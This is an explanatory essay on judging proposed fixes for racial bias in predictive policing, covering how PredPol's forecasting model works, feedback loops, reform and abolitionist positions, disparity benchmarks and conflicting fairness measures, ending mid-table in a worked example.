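# Reform or Abolition: How to Judge a Proposed Fix for Bias in Predictive Policing

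## What predictive policing does, and what reform and abolition mean

In predictive policing, police use past data and a statistical model to forecast crime, then act on the forecast. A department might forecast which city blocks will have a burglary tonight and send patrol cars there. It might instead score residents on how likely they are to shoot someone or get shot. American police departments began doing this in the late 2000s. From 2020, several cities dropped or banned it after years of complaints that the forecasts kept sending police to neighbourhoods they already patrolled heavily.

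The best-known product was PredPol. The Markup's *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021) examined where the software predicted crime. In Portage, Michigan, the neighbourhoods it selected for patrol had nine times the city's average proportion of Black residents, and it often recommended daily patrols in and around public housing. Such differences between groups or areas in patrols, stops, arrests or force are called enforcement disparities.

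People who want to end the disparity fall roughly into two camps. Reformers think cities can make policing and its tools fair enough to keep. Abolitionists think policing should shrink and eventually give way to other means of keeping people safe, so they don't see a corrected forecast as a remedy. A councillor or auditor judging a proposed fix will hear from both camps, and needs to know what the software does before weighing their arguments.

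### Places and people

Jillian Snider gives a short history of predictive policing in *What Works in American Policing Part 6* (2026), from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. The term became more widely used when William Bratton, then chief of the Los Angeles Police Department (LAPD), began working with federal officials on forecasting. In 2009 the National Institute of Justice, the research arm of the US Justice Department, paid seven agencies to develop models. Two years later it backed trials in Chicago and in Shreveport, Louisiana, with the RAND Corporation as evaluator. RAND's 2013 guide sorted the methods into four kinds: predicting where and when crimes will happen, predicting who will commit them, predicting who will be the victims, and identifying who committed past crimes. Snider points out that the last is more an investigative aid than a forecast, and in practice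 the field settled on two broad types of method.

Place-based prediction forecasts which small areas will have crime in a coming period. Person-based prediction scores or lists individuals as likely offenders or victims. From 2012, Chicago's police used a person-based tool called the Strategic Subject List, which ranked likely perpetrators and victims of violent crime. The programme ended in 2019 after investigations found it inaccurate, ineffective and racially biased (Ziosi and Pruss, 2024, *Evidence of What, for Whom?*). Person-based prediction continues, however. In September 2026, Techdirt's *predictive policing* page carried a 404 Media report that Border Patrol units were analysing Americans' financial activity and passing the results to local police, who then pulled over drivers they did not suspect of any specific crime.

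The difference between scoring people and forecasting places affects which fixes are possible. A score is assigned to a named person, who can at least in principle ask to see it and dispute it. A place forecast covers an area and affects whoever happens to be there.

### One forecast, from crime report to patrol

PredPol was place-based, and its developers published the method. *Randomized Controlled Field Trials of Predictive Policing* (Mohler, Short and colleagues, 2015) explains how it ran in three LAPD divisions.

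Suppose a thief breaks into a parked car on a Tuesday evening. The owner reports it and the police enter it in their records system. Every hour, software on the police server sends the date, time, address and crime type of new reports to a remote data centre, where a program converts each address into map coordinates. The map is a grid of squares 150 metres on a side, about the size of a city block. At four in the morning the program refits its model to the previous 365 days of records, scores every square, and maps the twenty highest-scoring squares in each division. Before the shift, a commander logs in and prints the map with a list of the nearest cross-streets, and officers receive the printout at roll call. In Los Angeles, they were told to use available time to "get in the box". The next morning's forecast uses any new incidents recorded by then.

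The score comes from a formula that seismologists use for earthquakes. Aftershocks follow an earthquake, most of them soon and nearby, and burglaries behave a little like that: after one break-in the same block runs a raised risk for a while. So each square has a steady background rate of crime, plus a boost after each recent crime that decays as the days pass. For square *n* at time *t*:

$$\lambda_n(t) = \mu_n + \sum_{t_n^i < t} \theta\,\omega\, e^{-\omega (t - t_n^i)}$$

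On the left, λ is the predicted rate of crime in that square. μ is the background rate, which the program estimates from the square's record over the year. The sum runs over every past crime in the square, and *tᵢ* is the time each one happened. θ is the average number of further crimes that one crime sets off, and ω sets how fast that effect fades. This is a Hawkes process, which statisticians call self-exciting because each event makes further events more likely. *Likelihood-Free Estimation for Spatiotemporal Hawkes processes with missing data* (2025) deals with fitting such a process when some crimes are missing from the records.

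Here is an example with invented numbers, taking θ as 0.2 and ω as 0.1 per day:

- Square A, background 0.020, one burglary yesterday: 0.020 + 0.2 × 0.1 × e^(−0.1) = 0.038 crimes a day.
- Square B, background 0.030, no recent burglary: 0.030 crimes a day.

Square A ranks higher this morning. If nothing else happens, its boost halves in about a week, and B overtakes it.

To find the real values, the program starts with a guess. For each past crime, it calculates the probability that the crime belonged to the background and the probability that an earlier crime triggered it. It then recalculates the values from those probabilities and repeats both steps until the values stop changing. The formula has no term for the effect of patrols, so it doesn't account for officers in the square deterring a burglary.

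The formula also contains no race, income or individual arrest history. PredPol emphasised this in its sales text, *PredPol Inc*, which lists the type, place and time of crime as the only inputs. But those inputs describe recorded incidents, so Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) conclude in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* that the output forecasts where residents will report incidents or officers will discover them, which may differ from where crime happens. How much it differs depends on the crime. The Los Angeles trial covered burglary, car theft and theft from cars, which police mostly record because a victim calls. They mostly record drug offences because an officer notices them, and the same sales text offers predictions of drug incidents and gang activity. With crimes of that sort, patrols produce records, and the records send more patrols to the same place. This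 is the feedback loop that critics of the software worry about most.

### How it differs from hot spots policing

Hot spots policing is an older practice that concentrates patrols where recent crime was densest, and it can be done without a model. Mohler and colleagues describe an experiment in Philadelphia in which researchers ranked hot spots by three years of crime counts, giving the latest year the most weight, and sent foot patrols to the same sixty places throughout. Predictive policing replaces the count with a forecast and makes a new list every day.

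The gain in accuracy was real but small in absolute terms. The team compared the model with an LAPD crime analyst in the Southwest Division, using only days when officers did not have the map under test, so that patrols could not distort the result. The model's squares contained 4.7% of the target crimes, and the analyst's contained 2.1%. The squares covered about 1.3% of the division's land, so the model did several times better than chance, but more than 95% of the target crimes happened outside its squares.

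A less noticed result, that the model kept choosing the same places, bears more directly on disparity. The developers presented the method as a way to follow moving hot spots, but in Southwest the model chose 97% of a day's squares again the next day and 62% a month later. For the analyst, the figures were 27% and 3%. People living in the model's squares would have had the same extra patrols week after week, while the analyst's choices would have spread the patrols more widely. The most likely reason for the repetition is that the model's ranking depends mostly on the background rate, which draws on a year of records.

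### A reform of officers' judgement

Police departments adopted this software partly as a cure for bias. Ziosi and Pruss note that scandals pushed some of the largest American departments towards "data-driven" policing, as a reform and as public relations. The reasoning has some merit. Officers left to choose where to drive rely on habit, possibly prejudice, and hunches that nobody can inspect. A formula has no prejudices of its own, and an outsider can check it. In *This is Not Minority Report*, Scannell, a critic, raises the reformer's question of whether an impartial equation would be better than the possible prejudices of a "bad apple" on the beat, if developers could correct the skew in the data.

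In *Predictive Policing for Reform?*, Shapiro (2019) argues that this promise is flawed, using HunchLab, a competitor of PredPol, as his case. He traces the problem to patrol itself, which brings protection but also stops, searches and sometimes force. A better map does not determine how much of each a neighbourhood ought to get. HunchLab's attempts to reduce bias therefore became a series of trade-offs and experiments that rested on unfalsifiable claims.

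In the Los Angeles trial, the LAPD told officers which squares to visit but let them choose their tactics on arrival. One team might look for stolen cars while another enforced every minor infraction. The model's predictions determined where officers went, but officers still decided whom to stop. If officers' prejudice is the main problem, a tool that works this way would probably be of limited help, even with clean data.

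### The two positions

The reform position has two versions that people often confuse. One uses the tool to fix the police, and the other fixes the tool itself. Snider, a good current example of the second, argues that crime clusters in a few places and among a small share of people, that strong evidence supports hot spots policing, and that prediction at its most disciplined extends the same idea. Snider concludes that departments should keep predictive policing if they use it carefully, confirm that it works, and add safeguards on bias, transparency and civil liberties.

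Reformers can cite the randomised part of the Los Angeles trial. On each of 510 days, a random draw decided whether officers got the model's map or an analyst's, and the officers did not know there was a difference. CrimeSolutions, the Justice Department's register of programme ratings, rates the method "Promising" and reports that patrols following the model cut the target crimes by an average of 7.4% per thousand minutes of patrol time. The analysts' maps had less than half that effect, and it was not statistically significant. The trial logged the minutes officers spent in the squares, but detailed records of their activity were not feasible, so it cannot show whether the lower crime came with more stops of Black residents.

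Reformers of policing more broadly ask for body cameras, bans on choke holds and stronger oversight. The George Floyd Justice in Policing Act, a federal bill introduced after a Minneapolis officer killed Floyd in 2020, included most of these measures. These reformers assume that bad policing is a failure to do the job properly.

Abolitionists deny that premise. The modern movement grew out of opposition to prisons, and Tulane University's *What is abolition?* notes that organisers' definitions vary and change. A central group is Critical Resistance, formed in the San Francisco Bay Area in 1997. The activist and scholar Angela Davis helped found it, and the geographer Ruth Wilson Gilmore belonged to its first organising collective. The group opposes the "prison industrial complex", its term for the government and industry interests that treat surveillance, policing and imprisonment as answers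 to social problems. Critical Resistance's *What is Abolition?* explains that the movement deliberately took its name from the campaign against slavery, whose members believed slavery could not be reformed, and states the aim as "to shrink the system into non-existence".

Mariame Kaba, an organiser who founded the group Project NIA, brought the argument for abolition to a wide audience in the New York Times in June 2020. Survived & Punished's *Yes, We Mean Literally Abolish the Police* (2020) reprints part of the article. Kaba asks for cuts in police budgets and officer numbers, with the money going to health care, housing, education and jobs, so that there is less need for police. She says this does not mean abandoning anyone to violence, and writes of the police, "We want to make them obsolete." Two years later Kaba and Andrea Ritchie, in The Nation's *Why We Don’t Say “Reform the Police”*,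 argued that police exist to enforce existing relations of power and property, and that reform fails because reformers misunderstand this. Their best evidence is Minneapolis, where the police claimed to have adopted 90% of the policies of President Obama's policing task force before an officer trained in de-escalation killed George Floyd.

That example shows that a department can adopt many reforms and still kill people. It does not show that the reforms had no effect elsewhere, or that the alternatives would keep people safer. Critics focus on the second point. Akbar's (2023) sympathetic account, *Non-Reformist Reforms and Struggles over Life, Death, and Democracy*, cites two of them. The legal scholar Rachel Barkow argues that an abolitionist framework may do more harm than good, and the philosopher Tommie Shelby argues that a reformed prison can be a legitimate means of fighting crime.

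### Non-reformist reform

Abolitionists do support partial changes, drawing on an idea from André Gorz, a French Austrian philosopher who wrote about socialism in the 1960s. Gorz did not expect capitalism to collapse on its own, and asked whether workers could win changes within it that the system would not simply absorb. He called these non-reformist reforms. The content of a reform mattered to Gorz, but the people demanding it also had to carry it out or control it themselves, so that winning it left them with more power for the next demand.

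Gilmore brought the term "non-reformist reform" into prison abolition in the 2000s. Her version, as Akbar quotes it, covers changes that "unravel rather than widen the net of social control through criminalization". Critical Resistance's *Breaking Down the Prison Industrial Complex* warns against creating "things we have to tear down later". In policing, a non-reformist reform is a partial change that reduces the power or size of the police, and a reformist reform tries to improve them. If a city's forecasts lead it to send too many patrols to one district, adjusting the data to spread the same patrols more evenly is a reformist reform, while cutting those patrol hours and spending the money on housing is a non-reformist one.

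### Abolishing a tool and abolishing the police

The word "abolish" is confusing here because a person can want to abolish predictive policing software and keep the police. Several cities have stopped using the software or banned it while keeping their police departments. *Five Ethical Challenges Facing Data-Driven Policing* lists Los Angeles, which ended its use of PredPol in the spring of 2020; Santa Cruz, California, which that June became the first American city to ban predictive policing; and Oakland, whose council voted unanimously for a ban in January 2021.

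The Los Angeles trial suggests what would remain if police dropped only the software. On the comparison days, the same officers got a map with squares of the same size, placed by an analyst by hand, which is hot spots policing. Banning the model might make patrols less repetitive, judging by how much the analyst's squares moved around, but it would not remove officers or change tactics. Rahman (2022), in *Police Technology and the Danger of Reform*, makes a related abolitionist argument that whether a technology is just depends mainly on who is using it. Few people think of water hoses as harmful, but American police turned them on Black protesters in the 1960s.

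Conversely, someone who wants no police may still use a crime model as evidence against them. Ziosi and Pruss interviewed 18 people, mostly in the Chicago area, from community organisations, universities and public bodies, about a prediction model that no department had deployed. Its developers had reported signs of biased enforcement in the city's data. Some interviewees wanted to use that finding to distribute patrols more equitably. Others saw it as a reason to reject prediction altogether, or to treat crime as a structural problem that calls for repairing communities. Some of the more powerful interviewees used it to reaffirm their own authority.

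## Deciding why enforcement is unequal

The people Ziosi and Pruss interviewed drew opposite conclusions from the same finding, largely because they disagreed about why police treat some neighbourhoods differently. Anyone judging a fix needs at least a working answer to that question. Bias training won't help much if the cause is a patrol plan, and a better plan would do little about officers who search Black drivers on weak grounds wherever they go.

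### Four explanations

The most familiar explanation is that individual officers are biased, knowingly or not. Several of the public officials in Chicago leaned toward this explanation. A county commissioner told Ziosi and Pruss that implicit bias did great damage and that police and judges must all attend training on it. If officer bias is the main cause, we would expect disparities to vary a good deal between officers who work the same streets at the same hours, and we would expect officers to search one group on weaker suspicion than another.

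Commanders may also put patrols in the wrong places. Even an unprejudiced officer will stop more Black people if she spends every shift in a Black neighbourhood. Evidence of this would be patrol time out of proportion to crime, along with a disparity that mostly disappears when an analyst compares people within the same district.

Or police may be responding to real differences in crime. Poverty and segregation concentrate violence in some districts, and police who go where the violence is will encounter more of the people who live there. One test is to look at offences whose records depend little on officers' choices, such as homicides and burglaries reported by victims. If these are as unevenly spread as patrols, crime probably explains much of the difference in patrols, though not what officers do once they arrive.

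Abolitionists think police enforce the law unequally because the institution exists to keep a racial and economic order. Historical evidence for this view would include disparities that survive new chiefs, new training and new software, reforms that leave the police with more money, and enforcement that follows wealth more closely than harm. Ugwudike (2022), in *Predictive Algorithms in Justice Systems and the Limits of Tech-Reformism*, applies a similar argument to software. The organisations with the money and skill to build prediction tools put their own priorities into them, and the people the tools are used on have no say. Ugwudike thinks technical fixes are useful only if they take those conditions into account.

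These explanations can all be true of the same city, so analysts have to work out how much each contributes. They mostly use three comparisons, each with a flaw that can badly mislead a council.

### Comparing stops with population

The simplest comparison is between a group's share of police stops and its share of the population. California has unusually good data because a 2015 law, the Racial and Identity Profiling Act (RIPA), requires officers to record every stop and the race they perceive. An advisory board publishes the results each year. According to the RIPA Board's *RIPA 2026 Report* (2026), Black people were 5.31% of residents and 12.09% of the people police stopped in 2024, so police stopped them about 128% more often than their population share predicts.

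The same table can correctly yield different measures of racial disparity, depending on the comparison group. White people were 32.63% of Californians and accounted for 31.28% of stops. Dividing the Black stop rate by the White stop rate gives a disparity ratio of about 2.4, while the official figure compares stops of Black people with the number expected if stops matched each group's share of the population.

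The disparity is not shrinking on the official measure. KFI AM 640's *Shocking LAPD Traffic Stop Stats Exposed* (2026) gives 126% for 2023, before the rise to 128%. The RIPA Board's draft *2027 Annual RIPA Report* (2026) gives 132% for 2025, based on nearly 5.5 million stops. Individual cities show similar disparities. In Riverside, Black residents make up 6.6% of the population but about 14.4% of stops over three years, according to the Raincross Gazette's *City Commission Acts on Data Showing Black Residents Stopped*.

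In England and Wales, police were 3.8 times as likely to stop and search a Black person as a White person in 2024/25, and 2.7 times as likely to search a Black child as a White child. A Home Office minister gave these figures in a written answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Stop and Search* (2026). The ratio for all ages was 3.7 a year earlier, according to *Turning a spotlight on stop and search* by StopWatch, which campaigns for fairer policing. StopWatch also calculates that officers used force on Black people about 3.5 times as often as on White people. The British and Californian stop figures are not directly comparable, because most Californian stops are for traffic violations and the British figures count only searches. The Home Office's *Stop and search, arrests, and mental health detentions, March 2026* (2026), published in October, has the tables for 2025/26.

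The main flaw in the population benchmark is that residents aren't the same people police could have stopped, because people commute, visit and drive through. The RIPA Board notes that it can't tell from its data whether police stopped a thousand people once each or a hundred people ten times each, and that where police stop someone may have little to do with where that person lives.

National averages can also mislead. The Metropolitan Police, which covers London, made 77% of all searches of Black people in England and Wales in the year to March 2021, so the national ratio reflects London more than anywhere else. The British government's *Stop and search* page, which gives that figure, no longer reports how many times as likely people in one ethnic group are to be searched as people in another.

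The ratio can be unstable in places with few Black residents. Dorset Police, a small force in south-west England, reported a ratio of 13 to 1 in the last quarter of 2025/26, up from 9.5 to 1 the quarter before. Only about 27 of its 481 searches that quarter (5.6%) were of Black people, so one busy operation could shift the ratio noticeably.

But even a perfect population benchmark would only establish that a disparity exists, which all four explanations predict. A disparity in forecasts doesn't identify its cause either. In *Liberal Condescension And Statistical Dishonesty Won't Help Crime Victims*, the journalist Jesse Singal objects to treating PredPol's focus on Black neighbourhoods as proof of bias. The objection is fair as far as it goes, since a forecast might be higher in a neighbourhood because crime is higher there. Testing that explanation requires a measure of crime.

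### Comparing police with crime

The crime benchmark uses the police-to-crime ratio, which is an area's share of police divided by its share of crime. Suppose Northside has 30% of a city's reported robberies and gets 45% of its patrol hours, for a ratio of 1.5, while Southside has 20% of the robberies and gets 10% of the hours, for a ratio of 0.5. A gap this large would be decent evidence that commanders are misallocating patrols. If both ratios were close to 1, a defender of the department could say that patrols follow crime.

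Recorded crime is a flawed benchmark because police produce some of the figures. Suppose two districts each have 100 drug sales a week. Police put 80% of their patrols in the first and 20% in the second, and record 40 and 10 sales respectively. The first district now has 80% of the patrols and 80% of the recorded crime, a ratio of 1. But it has only 50% of the actual sales, so its true ratio is 80 divided by 50, or 1.6. The benchmark therefore hides the disparity, and a forecasting model trained on those records would repeat the mistake.

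Sandra Mayson's *Bias In, Bias Out* (2019) distinguishes two possible reasons why records show more arrests of Black people. Police may arrest Black people more often than their offending warrants, in which case the data are distorted. Or the underlying rate of the crime may really differ between groups, often because of unequal conditions, in which case the data accurately reflect a real inequality. Mayson, a law professor, writes mainly about tools that score individuals, but the distinction also applies to places.

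If the data are distorted, nobody can use them to predict serious crime fairly, and Mayson thinks the prediction then can't justify coercion. If the data are accurate, altering the forecast only makes it wrong, and the authorities should instead change how they respond to risk. Analysts seldom know which case they are in, because they generally don't know true offending rates. An auditor can narrow the uncertainty by looking at one offence at a time, since homicide counts are fairly trustworthy but drug arrests are not. If a vendor pools the two, the auditor can't tell which case applies.

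California's records allow another rough check on whether officers' prejudice explains the unequal stops. Police initiated 93% of the 2025 stops and made the rest after a call for service, such as a 911 call. By the draft report's counts, Black people were 11.6% of the people in officer-initiated stops and 18.7% of those in stops that followed a call. The larger disparity after calls is hard to reconcile with the idea that officers' prejudice explains everything, and it fits a real difference in crime, or at least in demand for police. But it doesn't rule out prejudice among officers, because callers can be prejudiced, officers still choose whom to detain when they arrive, and about 89% of the stops of Black people did not follow a call.

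The other half of the ratio, the share of police, is often missing as well. Departments publish stops and arrests far more readily than patrol hours, so analysts use arrests to estimate police presence. The Los Angeles trial of PredPol is an exception, since its researchers logged the minutes officers spent in each square. Ziosi and Pruss mention researchers who used civilian dashcam footage to detect uneven police deployment. A council that pays for the patrol cars should ask for their location records before it accepts anyone's account of where police spend their time.

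Abolitionists have a different objection, which better data won't resolve. Although a crime count may show how many people in a district need help, it can't show that a patrol car is the right help to send.

### Comparing what searches find

The outcome test uses the results of searches instead of population or crime figures. Suppose officers find something illegal on 50 of the 200 White drivers they search and 30 of the 200 Black drivers, success rates of 25% and 15%. The lower rate for Black drivers suggests that officers search them on weaker suspicion, as the individual-bias explanation predicts.

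In California from 2019 to 2021, officers were less likely to find contraband when they searched Black and Latino people than when they searched White people, according to a press report on the RIPA Board's findings that Progressive Hub republished. Differences in crime alone can't easily explain this. If police search Black people more only because more of them are carrying contraband, those searches should succeed at least as often.

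The test has a well-known flaw. It compares average success rates, but the question is about the weakest search an officer is willing to make. A fair officer might search anyone with at least a 10% chance of carrying contraband. If half the White drivers she searches have a 12% chance and half have a 60% chance, she succeeds 36% of the time. If four in five of the Black drivers she searches have a 12% chance and one in five has a 60% chance, she succeeds about 22% of the time. The test would indicate bias even though she applied the same standard to both groups.

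Comparing success rates can also miss bias. Suppose another officer searches White drivers only when the chance of success is above 30%, and every White driver he searches has a 40% chance. He searches Black drivers whenever the chance is above 10%, and of those he searches, half have a 12% chance and half have a 68% chance. Both groups' success rates are 40%, even though he applies a lower bar to Black drivers.

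The definition of a successful search also varies. Finding a weapon is a fairly objective measure. In many British figures, though, a search counts as unproductive if it ended in no further action, which happened in 67% of searches in England and Wales in 2024/25, down from 69%. Officers decide whether to take further action, and StopWatch suspects that part of the drop comes from officers giving more warnings and using out-of-court resolutions more often. The outcome test also covers only people whom police searched, so it can't detect a patrol plan that sends ten times as many officers to one district, provided they search carefully.

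Given those limits, a lower success rate for searches of one group is a good reason to examine how officers decide whom to search, but it does not show that their decisions are the only problem.

### The argument from history

All three comparisons are based on the assumption that police exist to deal with crime, and test whether they do it evenly. Rahman, a lawyer who organises with the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition, rejects that assumption. Rahman argues that policing in the United States grew out of clearing Indigenous land, catching people who had escaped slavery, and controlling the poor and organised labour, and that reform has tended to enlarge it. Rahman draws on Naomi Murakawa's book *The First Civil Right* (2014), which traces how public outrage at police dogs and fire hoses in the 1960s led liberals in Washington to modernise the police. Federal money, equipment and standards followed.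 Rahman argues that these supported the militarised tactics police use now, so a reform meant to reduce violence made the police more lethal.

Data is part of the same history. August Vollmer, who became head of the LAPD in 1923 and whom many in law enforcement call the father of modern American policing, championed training and science. His police curriculum also taught eugenics. Rahman sees both as attempts to use research to fine-tune racial domination.

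A modern example is Operation LASER, an LAPD programme that listed people as well as places. Nearly half of the people listed were Black, about five times the Black share of the city's population. A defender could compare the lists with crime rates instead, since gun violence in Los Angeles is also very unequal. But the LAPD described everyone on the lists as a chronic offender, and the police commission's inspector general found that a fifth of them had never been arrested, which is hard to explain with crime records.

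Rahman also reports that in six months of 2016, police killed at least six people, all Black or Latino, inside the programme's zones. Nobody can tell whether LASER contributed without a count of killings in similar areas outside the zones, or in the same areas earlier. The department ended LASER in April 2019 and a year later announced a new framework, Data-Informed Community-Focused Policing, which Rahman regards as the old approach under a name that suggests reform.

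This history is weaker evidence than Murakawa's point about reform, because an institution's origins don't fix its present purpose. Many hospitals and universities also have ugly beginnings. Murakawa describes something that keeps happening and that an auditor can look for today, by checking whether the last reform left the department with more officers, money and data than before. If it did, and the disparity hasn't changed, the abolitionist explanation becomes much more plausible. If reforms elsewhere have cut both stops and disparities, that explanation becomes somewhat less plausible.

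Rahman and Mayson both doubt that dropping the software would solve much, because officers would go back to predicting crime in their heads, and those predictions would be just as unequal and harder to inspect. Mayson concludes that the authorities should change how they respond to risk, while Rahman concludes that they should abolish the police.

### The Chicago finding

Ziosi and Pruss's interviews were about a crime model that Victor Rotaru, Ishanu Chattopadhyay and colleagues published in 2022. The University of Chicago's *Algorithm predicts crime a week in advance* describes the model briefly for general readers. The team divided Chicago into tiles about 1,000 feet across and used the city's public records to track, day by day, the violent crimes (homicide, assault and battery), property crimes (burglary, theft and car theft) and arrests for those crimes in each tile. They left out drug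 offences, where biased enforcement is more likely to affect the records. The model identified places where past events helped predict later events elsewhere in the city, and combined those links to forecast events a week ahead.

The university puts the model's accuracy at about 90%. That means that, given one tile on a day with a crime and another on a day without one, the model gives the first a higher score about nine times in ten. But at the settings the team reported for Chicago, fewer than half of the model's alarms were correct.

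The finding about police began as a simulation in which the team raised the crime rate by 10%. Arrests rose in better-off neighbourhoods but fell in poorer ones, and the average across the city dropped by roughly 30%. The team ranked neighbourhoods by the city's hardship index, which combines measures such as income, unemployment and crowded housing.

A simulation is only as good as its model, so the team also looked for the pattern in the raw records. Crime in Chicago rises between February and summer by roughly the same percentage in rich and poor areas, which makes the season a natural experiment. From 2014 to 2017, arrests per crime rose in the wealthier communities over those months, relative to the city average, and fell elsewhere. The team concluded that when crime rises, wealthy areas draw the limited number of police officers away from poor ones.

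The seasonal check makes the pattern fairly convincing, but the explanation is less secure. The researchers had no data on where officers were, so they inferred movement from arrests. Arrests can fall for other reasons, for instance if witnesses in poorer areas are less willing to talk to detectives, or if summer crimes there are harder to solve. The team reports a similar pattern in seven other cities, but it used arrest data only for Chicago. For the other cities, its evidence was that the model predicted fewer recorded crimes in poor areas after a simulated rise in crime, which is a very indirect sign that police had left. The team also sorted neighbourhoods by wealth, so the results don't show how much race mattered separately.

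Taken at face value, the result is evidence that patrols are misallocated, but poor neighbourhoods seem to get too little response to serious crime, which is the opposite of the usual complaint. This doesn't contradict the stop figures, because the study leaves out drug offences and traffic stops, where officers have the most discretion. Police can easily stop a neighbourhood's young men every week and seldom catch its burglars. The result is hard to explain if police simply follow crime, since crime rose about equally and arrests did not. Abolitionists can easily explain it as police looking after property owners first.

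The finding is hard to act on. The team recommended allocating police more equitably, according to need, but warned that people might misread the results as showing too little policing in Black and Latino neighbourhoods and step up enforcement there. Chattopadhyay also said departments should not use the model to swarm neighbourhoods. But a department that allocates patrols by need will presumably send more officers to poorer districts. Departments can follow both pieces of advice only if those officers do something other than the enforcement people complain of, and the study doesn't suggest what that would be.

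### What 18 people made of it

Ziosi and Pruss approached 62 people and interviewed 18. Seven interviewees worked for community organisations, six were researchers, including one of the model's developers, and five came from the public sector, two of them police officers. Interviews averaged 39 minutes and covered what people understood by algorithmic bias, what they thought caused it, and what they wanted done about it. Ziosi and Pruss both read the transcripts for recurring themes and sorted the ways people used the finding into six groups.

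| Use | What interviewees did with the finding |
|---|---|
| Reform | Some researchers and police officers treated it as a fault in patrol allocation or officers' judgement, which better data, training or leadership could correct |
| Reaffirm | Some public-sector interviewees defended current practice or asked for more of it. One officer argued that police are where the data tell them to be |
| Reject | Some wanted nobody to use the tool, because it learns from a biased system. Others thought it expensive, hard to follow, or a slow route to something everyone knew |
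| Reveal | Researchers and organisers turned data on the authorities. One group worked with victims of police violence to build a model that predicts misconduct from complaints |
| Reframe | Community organisations described crime as a result of segregation and disinvestment, and wanted officials to admit that first |
| Repair | Some asked how the same information could help to build healthy communities, for instance by supporting survivors of violence |

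People's jobs didn't reliably predict their positions. The officer who most wanted a visible police presence worried that software would keep colleagues at their desks, and called policing a social job. The developer whom Ziosi and Pruss interviewed didn't want police to use the model directly to place patrols, while police officers said they would like to have it. Because the code is open source, the developer's wishes may have little effect on how the model is used.

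People also used the word "over-policed" in contradictory ways. The developers' finding implies that wealthy areas have more than their share of police, where the extra police are a privilege. Interviewees from community organisations and the public sector usually meant poorer areas with more crime, where extra police mean stops and arrests. One organiser described the police presence there as enforcement, not deterrence. A senior researcher said such places were both over-policed and under-policed. *How crime data incompleteness shapes ethnic disparities in predictive policing*, another study of Chicago, uses "potential over-policing" as a technical term for a forecast higher than the crime that occurred. A councillor who hears the word should ask whether the speaker means too many officers, too many stops or too high a forecast, because the remedies differ.

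Eighteen interviews can show the range of things people will do with a finding but not how common each view is, particularly as fewer than a third of those approached took part and early interviewees suggested many of the later ones. Several had never heard of the model before the interview. The authors say openly that they oppose developing this or similar tools in any form. That doesn't undermine their description of the six uses, which they support with quotations from all sides. It matters more for their conclusion that a response centred on affected communities would leave no room for crime prediction, which follows from their choice to give most weight to people whom the criminal justice system has harmed. The conclusion might well have been different if they had given equal weight to victims of crime in the same neighbourhoods or to the two police officers they interviewed.

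### Evidence that is awkward for each side

Reformers have to explain why disparities persist after so many reforms. California has recorded and published stops by race for years, yet the disparity between stops and population shares has risen slightly in each of the latest two years. In Britain, Gillian Fairfield's independent review of the Metropolitan Police reported in November 2026. According to StopWatch UK's *November 2026* (2026), the review accepted that the force had carried out reforms but found that this did not by itself show change. A department therefore cannot answer a question about disparity with a list of completed training courses.

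Abolitionists have to account for evidence of some improvement. A briefing by the Public Policy Institute of California (2026) on the state's 15 largest agencies found that the gap between Black and White residents in stops by police departments fell by 57% from 2019 to 2023, while the gap between Latino and White residents fell by only 7%. It links the change to a large drop in stops, which meant 142,000 fewer searches. In police departments, the share of stops that led to no enforcement halved, from 14% to 7%, and searches found contraband more often. Officers seem to have given up many of their least useful stops.

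This seems to contradict the RIPA Board's figures, but much of the conflict arises because PPIC measures the gap as a difference in stops per 100,000 residents, while the board measures it as a ratio. Suppose police stop 20,000 of every 100,000 Black residents in a year and 8,000 of every 100,000 White residents, then halve all their stops. The difference shrinks from 12,000 to 6,000, which leaves Black residents much better off, but the ratio stays at 2.5. The two bodies also cover different agencies and years, so some of the improvement may have faded since 2023.

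Reformers and abolitionists can both claim support from this change. It came from a fall in police activity, which abolitionists recommend, but it happened inside police departments that still exist. However, PPIC found little sign that racial gaps in how officers treat people during stops have narrowed, and in 2024 officers took an average of 0.94 actions, such as a search or handcuffing, per stop of a Black person and 0.56 per stop of a White person.

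Many residents of heavily policed neighbourhoods also seem to want police there, which is awkward for abolitionists. One of the officers in Chicago called them a silent majority, and the senior researcher said people in those communities ask for more police because they live with so much violence. Neither is a neutral witness. Stronger evidence comes from a community worker who opposes more policing but said much the same about older Black residents. The worker said this was because police are the only tool they know.

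That explanation may be right, but it should be tested, because it lets activists dismiss whatever residents say. A council can test it by offering residents an alternative and seeing what they choose. It should ask separately how often they want to see an officer, how often they want officers to stop people, and what they would buy with the same money. If it asked only whether they wanted more or fewer police, the council couldn't distinguish someone who wants a faster response to a burglary call from someone who wants the corner searched every night.

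## Choosing the test a fix must pass

Whether police stops in California have become fairer depends partly on whether an analyst reports a difference or a ratio. A vendor or police chief who sees the results before choosing a measure can make almost any change look like a success. A council should therefore choose its test before it hears a proposal, and know what that test leaves out.

### What reformers measure

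Reformers mostly rely on four measures:

- The disparity ratio compares two groups' rates of stops, arrests or patrols, and is 1 when the rates are equal.
- Equal police share means that each neighbourhood gets the same share of the city's patrols as it has of the city's residents.
- The police-to-crime ratio is 1 when an area's share of police matches its share of crime.
- Equal accuracy means that a model's forecasts are as reliable, or its mistakes as rare, in one group's neighbourhoods as in another's.

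A city usually can't satisfy all four. Suppose Eastside has 30% of a city's residents and half of its reported robberies. Equal police share would give it 30% of the patrols, for a police-to-crime ratio of 0.6, and much less police time per robbery than elsewhere. If the city sent half its patrols to Eastside, the ratio would be 1, but residents would have 2.3 times as many patrols per head as everyone else. Which is worse depends largely on what the patrols do. Most people want at least their share of officers answering burglary calls, but would rather not have officers searching teenagers. An hour of either activity counts the same in both measures.

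Equal accuracy has two common meanings, and they conflict. Peter Salib, a law professor, explains both in *Abolition by Algorithm*. Under predictive parity, a score means the same thing for every group, so if a model labels people "high risk", the same proportion of each group goes on to commit a crime. Under error-rate parity, the model makes serious mistakes, such as labelling a harmless person dangerous, at the same rate for every group. Salib writes about scores for people, but the definitions also work for places.

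In an invented example, Eastside and Westside each have 1,000 map squares, and Eastside has twice as many burglaries. In both districts the model flags half of the squares that will have a burglary, and half of its flags are correct.

| | Eastside | Westside |
|---|---|---|
| Squares with a burglary this week | 200 | 100 |
| Squares the model flags | 200 | 100 |
| Flagged squares that have a burglary | 100 | 50 |
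| Squares without a burglary | 800 | 900 |
| Of those, squares the model flags anyway | 100 (12.5%) | 50 (5.6%) |

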